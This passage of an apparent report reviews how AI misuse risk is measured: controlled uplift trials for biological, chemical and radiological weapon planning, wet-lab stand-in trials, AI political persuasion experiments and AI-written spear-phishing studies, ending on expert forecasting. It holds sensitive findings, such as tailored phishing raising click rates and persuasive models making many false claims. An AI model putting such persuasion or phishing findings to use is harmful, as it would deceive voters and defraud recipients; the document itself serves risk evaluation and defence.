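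The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts had attempted. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the comparison with other novices is more trustworthy. Even that comparison rests on just ten people for six of the eight sets, however many questions they answered.

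On most sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who used AI. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the novices scored 25.3% and the best model scored 49.2%. People evidently rejected or spoiled some good answers. A benchmark score would have overstated what these users could do at the time, but it might be a better guide to what they could do with practice.

RAND's null result and this large gain are compatible. The models of 2025 were much stronger than those of 2023, and the tasks were different. A chatbot is better suited to a question with a correct answer than to an open-ended plan that has to work as a whole. We can't tell from either study how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

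### Amazon's trial in four domains

Like RAND, Amazon had people write plans, but it used far more participants. It tested a model it had not yet released. For each type of weapon, it divided the participants into three groups. One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Another only wrote a plan without the model. The third had the model from the start. This let Amazon check whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. Under Amazon's rule, the gain had to be significant and sufficiently large in both comparisons.

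Only the radiological plans met the criterion for material uplift. Yet graders had judged the model's instructions at least as good as an expert's in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological cases, 26% of nuclear cases and 19% of biological cases. Testing only the model's answers would have made the chemical and radiological dangers look alike, but the control groups showed that people without the model wrote chemical plans of similar technical quality. This is the best evidence so far in favor of controlled trials.

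However, no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time, which would exaggerate the model's help with revision. On the other hand, requiring both comparisons to show a gain makes a real effect easier to miss. If each comparison had a 70% chance of detecting an effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 49% of the time. A company might accept that to avoid false alarms, but one more worried about releasing a dangerous model might prefer to act when either comparison shows a gain.

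Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the radiological result and updated the filter that screens its conversations. It repeated the test under the same rules, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold. The retest is useful because it checks the safeguards against the same measure that revealed the problem. Like RAND's trial, though, it applies only to a model with its safeguards in place.

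### How one participant can dominate a result

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a much smaller trial. The American developer wanted to know whether Beam, its first openly downloadable model, would help novices more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Twenty people with no scientific education beyond school, ten using each model, had five hours to write a plan for a biological weapon.

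The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten people with Kimi scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the average would fall to about 1.1. Reflection reported the outlier and said the result was not statistically significant, though it still saw evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam.

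Simply discarding the high score would be a mistake, because if a thousand people tried to misuse a model, the few who did exceptionally well might cause all the harm. The median, the score of the middle participant, is zero in both groups and doesn't reflect the high scorer at all. One high scorer among ten participants gives a very imprecise estimate of how common such people are, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. A trial meant to measure rare successes needs many more participants than one that measures an average.

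Reflection also concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. Its trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift directly. The zeros support part of the claim, because the typical participant got the lowest possible score and the models therefore cannot have raised it. But the trial does not show whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well with a search engine.

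### What goes wrong in practice

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had run such trials or were running them. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed were about worst-case misuse. Several of the problems hardly arise in drug trials.

Unlike a drug, a chatbot can change during a trial if its developer updates it. One practitioner preparing a study noticed that a model had started to refuse more requests, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If everybody in the AI group experiences the change at the same time, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result applies to a product that changed during the study. If some people finish before the change and others after it, the group has not received a single treatment. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through their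 study. They added it for realism, and only 11% of participants used it. Researchers could avoid such changes by using a fixed version, but they would need the developer to provide it.

People in the control group may use AI anyway. One practitioner pointed out that a patient who doesn't receive an experimental drug probably can't get it elsewhere, whereas anybody with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, and 30% of the control group secretly use it. The control group's success rate then rises to 56%, and the measured gain shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. The researchers would need about 186 people in each group instead of 93 to have the same chance of detecting the gain.

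Practitioners suggest monitoring participants, blocking AI sites, or lending out restricted laptops. They also suggest an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty and researchers can exclude their results. Zhang and colleagues recorded all use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argued that most people answering the written questions had little reason to cheat, because they worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good results.

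Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One practitioner expected little uplift among people who had never used a chatbot, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can train everybody beforehand or adjust for skill afterwards, but they still have to decide what the trial is meant to find out. Another practitioner distinguished between how well people use a model today and how well they will use it a few years after its release, and said that studies often confuse the two. A company deciding whether to release a model permanently needs to know about later use, but a trial with untrained users measures current use.

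Finally, people know whether they have the AI. Those who do may try harder because they expect to succeed, while those who don't may give up sooner. Psychologists call these expectancy effects, and there is no placebo for a chatbot. Reflection could hide the names of its two models because everybody had one, but that meant it couldn't compare people with and without AI. The practitioners' accounts leave open whether researchers should try to remove expectancy effects. These effects distort measurements of the model's ability, but a real attacker would also know about the AI and might attempt something only because of it.

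Some of the remedies conflict. A short trial in a locked room keeps the model from changing during the study and the control group from using AI, but real attackers can take months and use whatever they like. A longer trial with fewer restrictions is more realistic, but it gives participants more opportunities to break the rules.

### Nobody carried out the plans

In the RAND and Amazon studies, experts judged whether the plans would work, but nobody tried them. A larger sample would not remove this limitation. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's point that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. Zhang and colleagues could check answers against a key, but they too tested only work on paper or a computer.

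Graders can agree and still be wrong, because several experts can share the same mistaken idea of what would work. They might overrate a plan that is complete and fluent but needs skills its author lacks. They might also underrate a flawed plan whose author would notice and fix the flaws along the way. Either error could bias the comparison if AI affects how good plans look more, or less, than it affects whether they would work.

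Amazon's researchers consider some artificiality unavoidable, since nobody may carry out such an attack to see whether it succeeds. But people can do harmless stand-in tasks, and the research organization Active Site ran a trial in which novices did them in a real laboratory.

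## The case for trials in a real laboratory

A person can write a correct plan and still be unable to carry it out. People who favour laboratory trials therefore argue that a plan is no evidence of danger until someone tries to follow it. Active Site compares high scores on biology benchmarks to memorizing a driver's manual, which doesn't show how well somebody drives.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. It treats lack of practical skill as one of the main barriers to novices making biological weapons, and it uses the term "real uplift" for an improvement in what people can do in a laboratory, as opposed to what they know.

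*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot from the University of Virginia, argues that written tests "tend to reward plausible narration", whereas in laboratory work such narration fails as soon as it departs from reality. The title refers to an early stage of the pilot, when a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The mistake was obvious to a volunteer standing at the machine, but someone grading a written answer could easily miss it.

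Laboratory trials can also increase concern about misuse. Many sceptics believe amateurs would fail because biology depends on tacit knowledge. If untrained people using only the internet do well, that belief becomes harder to defend, regardless of whether AI helps.

### Two exercises from before AI

The American government ran exercises of this kind decades before chatbots existed. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, hired three physicists to find out whether newcomers could design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified information. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), all three had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience in nuclear physics.

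The exercise ended in 1967 with the conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that has published the declassified records. The Archive also reports that the designers learned their device would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb "if constructed and tested".

Nobody built or tested the bomb design, so the case that it would work rested on expert opinion, as it did for the plans in the RAND and Amazon trials. The exercise weakened the hope that keeping bomb design secret would be enough to stop a new country from getting nuclear weapons, but it didn't show whether a small group could obtain the nuclear material and do the engineering.

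Project Bacchus went further because its staff produced physical material. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, wanted the project to simulate a secret biological weapons programme run by a hostile state or a terrorist group. *Nevada Test Site*, a page by the research group GlobalSecurity, dates the project's start to 1997 and reports that it produced a small quantity of a harmless substitute. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) dates the work at the site to 1998 through 2000 and cites agency officials who said the germs were not lethal.

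The project provided stronger evidence than a paper design would have, because the staff could have failed. But a defence agency with a secure site has advantages that a lone amateur lacks, and a single project can't show how much each advantage mattered.

### Why researchers use stand-in tasks

No responsible institution would test whether novices can make a dangerous pathogen by letting them try, so researchers use stand-in tasks. The Los Alamos researchers put safety first when choosing a task, so that no likely beginner's mistake would create a hazard. They also want the task to resemble work the attacker in the scenario would do, and to be one that almost nobody can complete without AI, since otherwise AI has little room to help.

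Their other two criteria concern measurement. The task should divide into parts that people can attempt separately, so that someone who fails an early part can still show how well they do on later ones. Observers should also be able to measure the results instead of judging them by eye.

These criteria are hard to satisfy all at once. A very difficult task is a good test only if some people can complete it with AI. If two groups have about 75 people each and nobody succeeds without AI, five successes with AI would be enough for a statistically significant result. If nobody succeeds with AI either, the researchers can rule out a large effect on completing the task, but they learn almost nothing about a small one.

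Stand-in tasks also leave much of the scenario untested. The researchers supply the room, equipment and materials, whereas an attacker would have to obtain them without attracting attention. Participants don't produce a weapon in quantity or use one. Success on a stand-in task therefore shows that a person has some of the skills an attacker would need, but falls far short of showing that an attack would work.

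### Two small pilots

In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory comparison with eight people, some of whom had a version of Claude while the others had only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift. But even the people without AI did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to improve the results. The company tentatively concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested, but acknowledged that the tasks were fairly basic.

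The Los Alamos pilot recruited ten employees of the laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet. On their first attempt at a three-day procedure, three of the five with AI completed it, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about one time in four.

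The gap narrowed after a second attempt, by which point four people with AI and three without had completed the procedure. Chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for only three people with AI and two without, so the other two had apparently completed the procedure without making it. Staff had also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates are a poor guide to what a novice could do alone.

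The Los Alamos researchers concluded that such studies should focus on describing how AI helps or hinders people, because participants vary too much for significance tests to be useful. Close observation revealed the imaginary red button, which a success rate would not have shown. But a government deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards also has to know how large the effect is, and a study of ten people can't provide a useful estimate.

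By one rule of thumb, if an attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the trial's group with AI should have at least 100 people. A group of that size can detect a success that occurs about 1% of the time, although more than a third of such trials would still contain no success.

### The Active Site trial

In summer 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest and longest trial of AI and novices in a biology laboratory. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people from the Boston area took part. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but most were undergraduates and half studied a biological science, so they were better educated in biology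 than most of the public.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could switch between the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were off. This made the trial a better test of the models' abilities than RAND's, in which the safeguards were on.

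Participants worked alone on five stand-in tasks that together model the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. The main measure was whether a person completed all three tasks that Hong and colleagues considered the core of the process.

The researchers also addressed several weaknesses of earlier trials. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups. They blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. Only four of the group's 76 members later reported using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants submitted their work under code names, and the scientists who assessed it didn't know who had used AI. These scientists measured physical samples, so well-written answers could not influence their assessments.

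Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and finished the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. After the sessions ended, they lowered the standard for one task because the limited supplies had made the original one unrealistic. They still didn't know which group any result came from, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either group.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate.

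### How large an effect the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference with about 75 people in each group. Forecasters had also expected many more successes in both groups than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines that error.

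The low success rate greatly reduced the trial's statistical power. The plan assumed that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.15. That ratio would raise a baseline of 6.6% to about 14%, an increase the trial would have detected a little less than half the time. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%.

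AI would have had to raise the success rate to roughly 20%, three times the 6.6% baseline, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At that rate, about 15 of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded instead of four. This calculation assumes 76 people in each group and a one-sided 5% test, which can detect only an improvement with AI. The required rate is about 22% under the exact test that the researchers adopted because successes were so rare. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would have taken about 250 people in each group.

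The trial still provides evidence against a very large effect. Its 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The researchers had assumed a gain of almost 22 points when planning the trial, and forecasters had predicted 15, both well outside the interval. For these people, tasks and models, AI almost certainly did not make it common to complete the core tasks within eight weeks.

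However, the trial can't rule out a doubling, which could matter if many people tried. Among 1,000 similar novices, a doubling would mean about 66 more completing the core tasks. They would still be far from having a weapon, but a developer could not reasonably say the model had contributed nothing.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

Results for individual tasks were more favourable to AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five, and its clearest lead was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory).

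| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from a model of all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference between the two groups in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance among all 153 participants and reached it among the 128 who attended regularly. The result for all participants is more trustworthy because people could drop out for reasons connected with the AI, and the remaining groups might then not be comparable. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons.

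People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. That could matter to someone with a deadline or limited supplies, even if the final success rate were the same. Biologists usually learn this skill from a mentor, so the high success rate without AI suggests, like Anthropic's pilot, that novices can acquire some tacit knowledge without one.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, including those at which many people succeeded, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in this interval. Its upper end matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.

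Under the model, the probability that AI helps on a typical task is 85.5%, which is some reason to expect a benefit but not enough to be confident. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. It also assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, although the AI group was behind on one of them.

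The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the steps, more people got there with AI than without it. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. A few able people could therefore put their group ahead at many steps in a row, which makes luck a more plausible explanation than it would be for independent results. A separate analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

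Partial progress is relevant to the scenario because the trial stopped after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could continue. If AI helps people start and make progress, more of them might eventually succeed. The trial can't show whether they would, because the people who got further may have reached a later obstacle that AI could not help them overcome.

### What the trial left out

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They worked with harmless, unrelated materials and never had to combine the tasks into one process. The researchers also simplified some of the work. The virus they chose can't multiply on its own and, according to Active Site, scientists generally consider it simpler to make than influenza.

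These choices probably made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Other conditions made it harder, because participants could not ask anyone for help, post questions online, study between sessions or continue after the eighth week. It is unclear which set of conditions mattered more. The effect of either set on the uplift is also unclear, because making a task easier can increase or reduce the difference that AI makes.

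The order of the tasks makes the results for each one harder to interpret. Participants could choose which of the available tasks to attempt, but some became available later than others, and one required them to have completed an earlier task. A group's success rate on one task therefore depended partly on how its members had done on other tasks and how they had spent their time.

The participants may not have used the AI as effectively as they could have. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so heavier use alone might not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. During the trial, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

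The models were at fault too. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given wrong advice and that newer ones might help more.

The trial also tested only novices working alone. A laboratory technician may recognize bad advice and ask better questions, and a team can divide the work. AI might help such people more or less than it helps a lone novice, and this trial provides no direct evidence about them.

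### The cost, and the lack of a repeat

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to an account that one of its co-authors wrote for METR, which evaluates AI models. This is about $12,000 per participant, but most of the expense was fixed, so a larger trial would cost less per participant. The same account gives an estimate of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and a cost of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. However, benchmarks are much cheaper to repeat.

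The co-author regards time and skilled staff as bigger obstacles than money. Four people spent more than a year preparing and running the trial, and companies released four new leading models during the trial. Most developers have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The co-author therefore recommends running laboratory trials about every six months and using benchmarks in between. The Los Alamos researchers suggest a similar combination, in which large trials would show where AI helps people and benchmarks would then test new models on those points.

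A company that follows this approach may release a dangerous model before the next trial reveals the danger. In METR's account, this risk is acceptable if misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards. A developer can't tighten safeguards on a model that anyone can download, because it can't take the model back. The account also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary.

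According to METR's account, the trial persuaded several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. It also measured how well novices do with only the internet, which had been a major point of disagreement, and later trials can use that result as a baseline. The baseline should stay valid longer than the estimate of AI's effect, because the internet will probably change less than the models do.

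Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Active Site's 2025 trial with the models of 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites the 2025 trial as evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks. In November, Reflection AI reported that its laboratory trials were at an early stage. If trials were run every six months, two more would have followed Active Site's by now.

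## Experiments in persuasion and phishing

Tests of persuasion and phishing can come much closer to the feared harm than the biological trials, in which researchers had to stop at written plans or use stand-in tasks. Phishing is sending deceptive messages that get people to click a link or reveal information, and spear phishing tailors those messages to the recipient. A researcher can shift a participant's opinion on a public policy, or get them to click a harmless link, and then explain what happened. The participant experiences a mild version of what the scenario predicts, so researchers can observe whether the message works instead of asking a panel of experts to guess.

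Such tests are also cheap enough to run at large scale. The largest set of persuasion experiments had almost 77,000 participants, enough to detect effects of less than one percentage point. That is about 500 times as many participants as the Active Site laboratory trial had.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments with UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 AI models. In the treatment group, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

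Persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points, and the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8. These figures are average shifts in opinion, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Talking with GPT-4.5 was about 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

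In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The conversations had only three to five rounds, but they changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

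Neither set of experiments measured uplift, because neither compared AI with the human persuaders a campaign could use instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supplied that baseline. Its human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. A skilled person could therefore have given a campaign almost two-thirds of the AI's effect, though at a much higher cost per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

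The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

### Facts mattered more than personal targeting

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models persuade more when they tailor their arguments to each person, as many fear AI will do to exploit voters' weaknesses. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age and party. This personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

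Telling the models to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the simple instruction. A model's size mattered, but less than its later training. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. With extra training for persuasion, a small model that anyone can download matched or beat the older of those two versions. Limits on the largest commercial models would therefore not stop a determined propagandist from getting persuasive AI.

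The extra facts were often wrong. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' checkable claims were rated accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. But participants were poor at noticing errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

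Accuracy also varied with the side a model argued for. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that the models in the voter study could spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A campaign using such models could therefore mislead voters without intending to.

### Opinions and actions can move separately

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, because rating an opinion commits them to nothing. Participants were debriefed afterwards. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

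The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other. With so few versions, only correlations above about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second would have been statistically significant, so a moderate link may exist. But the fact-heavy approach was the best of the eight at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An opinion survey could therefore miss an AI campaign that wins by getting existing supporters to vote.

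Persuasion also had strong but short-lived effects on charitable giving. In one of the 2026 experiments on human and AI persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

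### Phishing tests on people

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues found that recipients clicked on AI-written emails more often than on generic ones, but less often than on emails that people designed with an established method.

A year later, the AI had caught up with human experts in an experiment with 101 people, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The AI's emails and the experts' emails each drew clicks from 54% of recipients. Participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but the researchers told them about the phishing only afterwards, since a warning would have made them suspicious. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published the same four click rates in a journal, so that article is not a replication.

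Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a far larger test on 7,741 university staff. The test was part of the university's compulsory security training, so individual staff did not consent and could not withdraw. An elected staff council approved the training, and the university warned staff about the phishing exercise in advance and debriefed them. The researchers recorded clicks anonymously.

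| Experiment | Participants | Generic emails | Expert or tailored emails by people | AI emails | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 4.1% (by people), 3.7% (by AI) | 24.2% | 10.0% | – |

The 2024 tie between AI and human experts is weak evidence that they were equally good. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 28 percentage points worse for AI to 28 points better. The gap between AI and the generic email is too large to be luck, but the AI emails were tailored to each recipient and the generic one barely was, so that comparison can't separate the benefit of AI from that of personalization.

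Czybik and colleagues tested generic and tailored emails from AI and from people, so they could separate the effect of AI from the effect of tailoring. For generic emails, AI made no real difference. AI-tailored emails had a click rate of 10%, about 2.4 times that of generic emails written by people, but emails tailored by people did much better still. Only 100 staff received the human-tailored emails, so their true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the rate for AI-tailored emails.

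The two studies differ on whether AI matches skilled people partly because they used different human baselines. In the 2024 study, the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote one for each person. In the 2026 study, people also tailored each email. The 2026 researchers also used small models that ran on their own computers, so stronger models might narrow the gap. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, adds that the warning and earlier training probably lowered the click rates.

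Personal details thus helped much more in phishing than in political argument. One likely reason is that a phishing email has to look like part of the recipient's work, whereas a good argument about a policy can be the same for everyone. More detail is not always better, though. Staff with the most public information about them clicked on the AI's tailored emails least often. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers rate simulated phishing emails. With each of three added layers of workplace detail, the odds that participants said they would click rose by 28%, but details that didn't fit made them suspicious. The researchers used a survey because a field test would have meant sending highly personal, deceptive emails to real workplaces, and they do not treat stated intentions as a measure of real clicks.

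Older people are a frequent target of fraud, so in 2025 Heiding worked with journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. The journalists picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen, as a criminal might. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% clicked. Reuters reported no comparison with human-written emails, so the test shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people but not that it fools them more often. Reuters also reported that 5.8% of simulated scam emails that companies sent to their own staff succeeded, but that rate isn't directly comparable because the messages and recipients were different.

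Comparisons of click rates between phishing emails by different authors mean little, because the choice of email could affect the result more than the choice of author. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 7,225 students each received one of eight simulated phishing emails. The average click rate was 13.3%, but one email reached 37.3%.

### A click is not a loss, and an answer is not a vote

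A click is only one step in a fraud, and none of these experiments measured how often a click leads to a loss. One of the older volunteers who clicked told Reuters that he had once given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

The persuasion experiments have a similar gap, because people can tell a researcher that they now prefer another candidate and still vote as they always have, or not vote at all. Some may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, especially in the voter study, where they knew the AI would try to persuade them. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since some effects lasted for months, but those effects do not show how anybody voted.

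Attention may be the larger problem. Participants in the 2025 experiments needed only two exchanges to earn their fee but stayed for seven on average, which suggests the conversations interested them. Still, they had signed up for a paid study. Outside a study, people have to notice the message, reply and keep reading while other things compete for their time. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions that made AI most persuasive, including a typical conversation of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that people who would never join such a study may respond differently.

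### Small effects and cheap contact

People who take the threat seriously can reply that an attacker doesn't need a high success rate if each attempt costs almost nothing. Czybik and colleagues needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 tailored emails by hand, or about half an hour per click. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. Heiding and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large, although their experiment measured clicks, not income.

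But the baseline for mass fraud is generic email, which criminals could already send for almost nothing. At the click rates in the university study, 10,000 generic emails would produce about 400 clicks and 10,000 AI-tailored ones about 1,000. If one click in a hundred led to a loss for either kind of email, the number of victims would rise from four to ten.

The effect on an election depends even more on how many voters the AI reaches. Suppose that a million people vote and that a conversation with AI makes one participant in 50 switch from one main candidate to the other. If 10,000 voters have such a conversation, 200 votes switch and the margin changes by 400. If half a million have one, the margin changes by 20,000, or two percentage points, which would decide a close race. The total would be smaller if rival campaigns also used AI and partly cancelled each other out, or if the conversations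 replaced canvassing that would have changed some of the same votes.

Repeated contact might offset the fading effects, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. They note that political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle. Campaigns can send texts cheaply, but getting recipients to spend 14 minutes discussing politics may be expensive.

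## The case for structured expert forecasts

Researchers can send a phishing email to volunteers, but they can't release a pathogen to measure how many people it kills. Even a perfect laboratory trial would not show how many people want to make a biological weapon, how many would do so without being caught, or how far the disease would spread. Someone has to estimate these things to turn a test result into a level of risk.

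Supporters of structured forecasting argue that companies and governments already estimate the risk of misuse whenever they release a model or require a safeguard, but usually leave their estimates unstated. Two officials may agree that a risk is low but real while one is thinking of 1% a year and the other of 0.005%. Writing the numbers down lets other people criticize them and see which assumption the decision depends on.

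*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* treats test scores as indicators of risk rather than measures of it. For example, OpenAI's report on its o1 model contained many measurements of biological ability but no estimate of what they meant for real harm. The paper cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

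Putting a number on a guess can make it look like a measurement. In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) supports quantifying the risk but cites two analyses of nuclear terrorism that reached vastly different conclusions from similar models. How much a forecast can be trusted therefore depends on the procedure behind it and its author's record.

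### How an elicitation works

Most procedures descend from the Delphi method of the 1960s. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of one another's answers, and then answer again.

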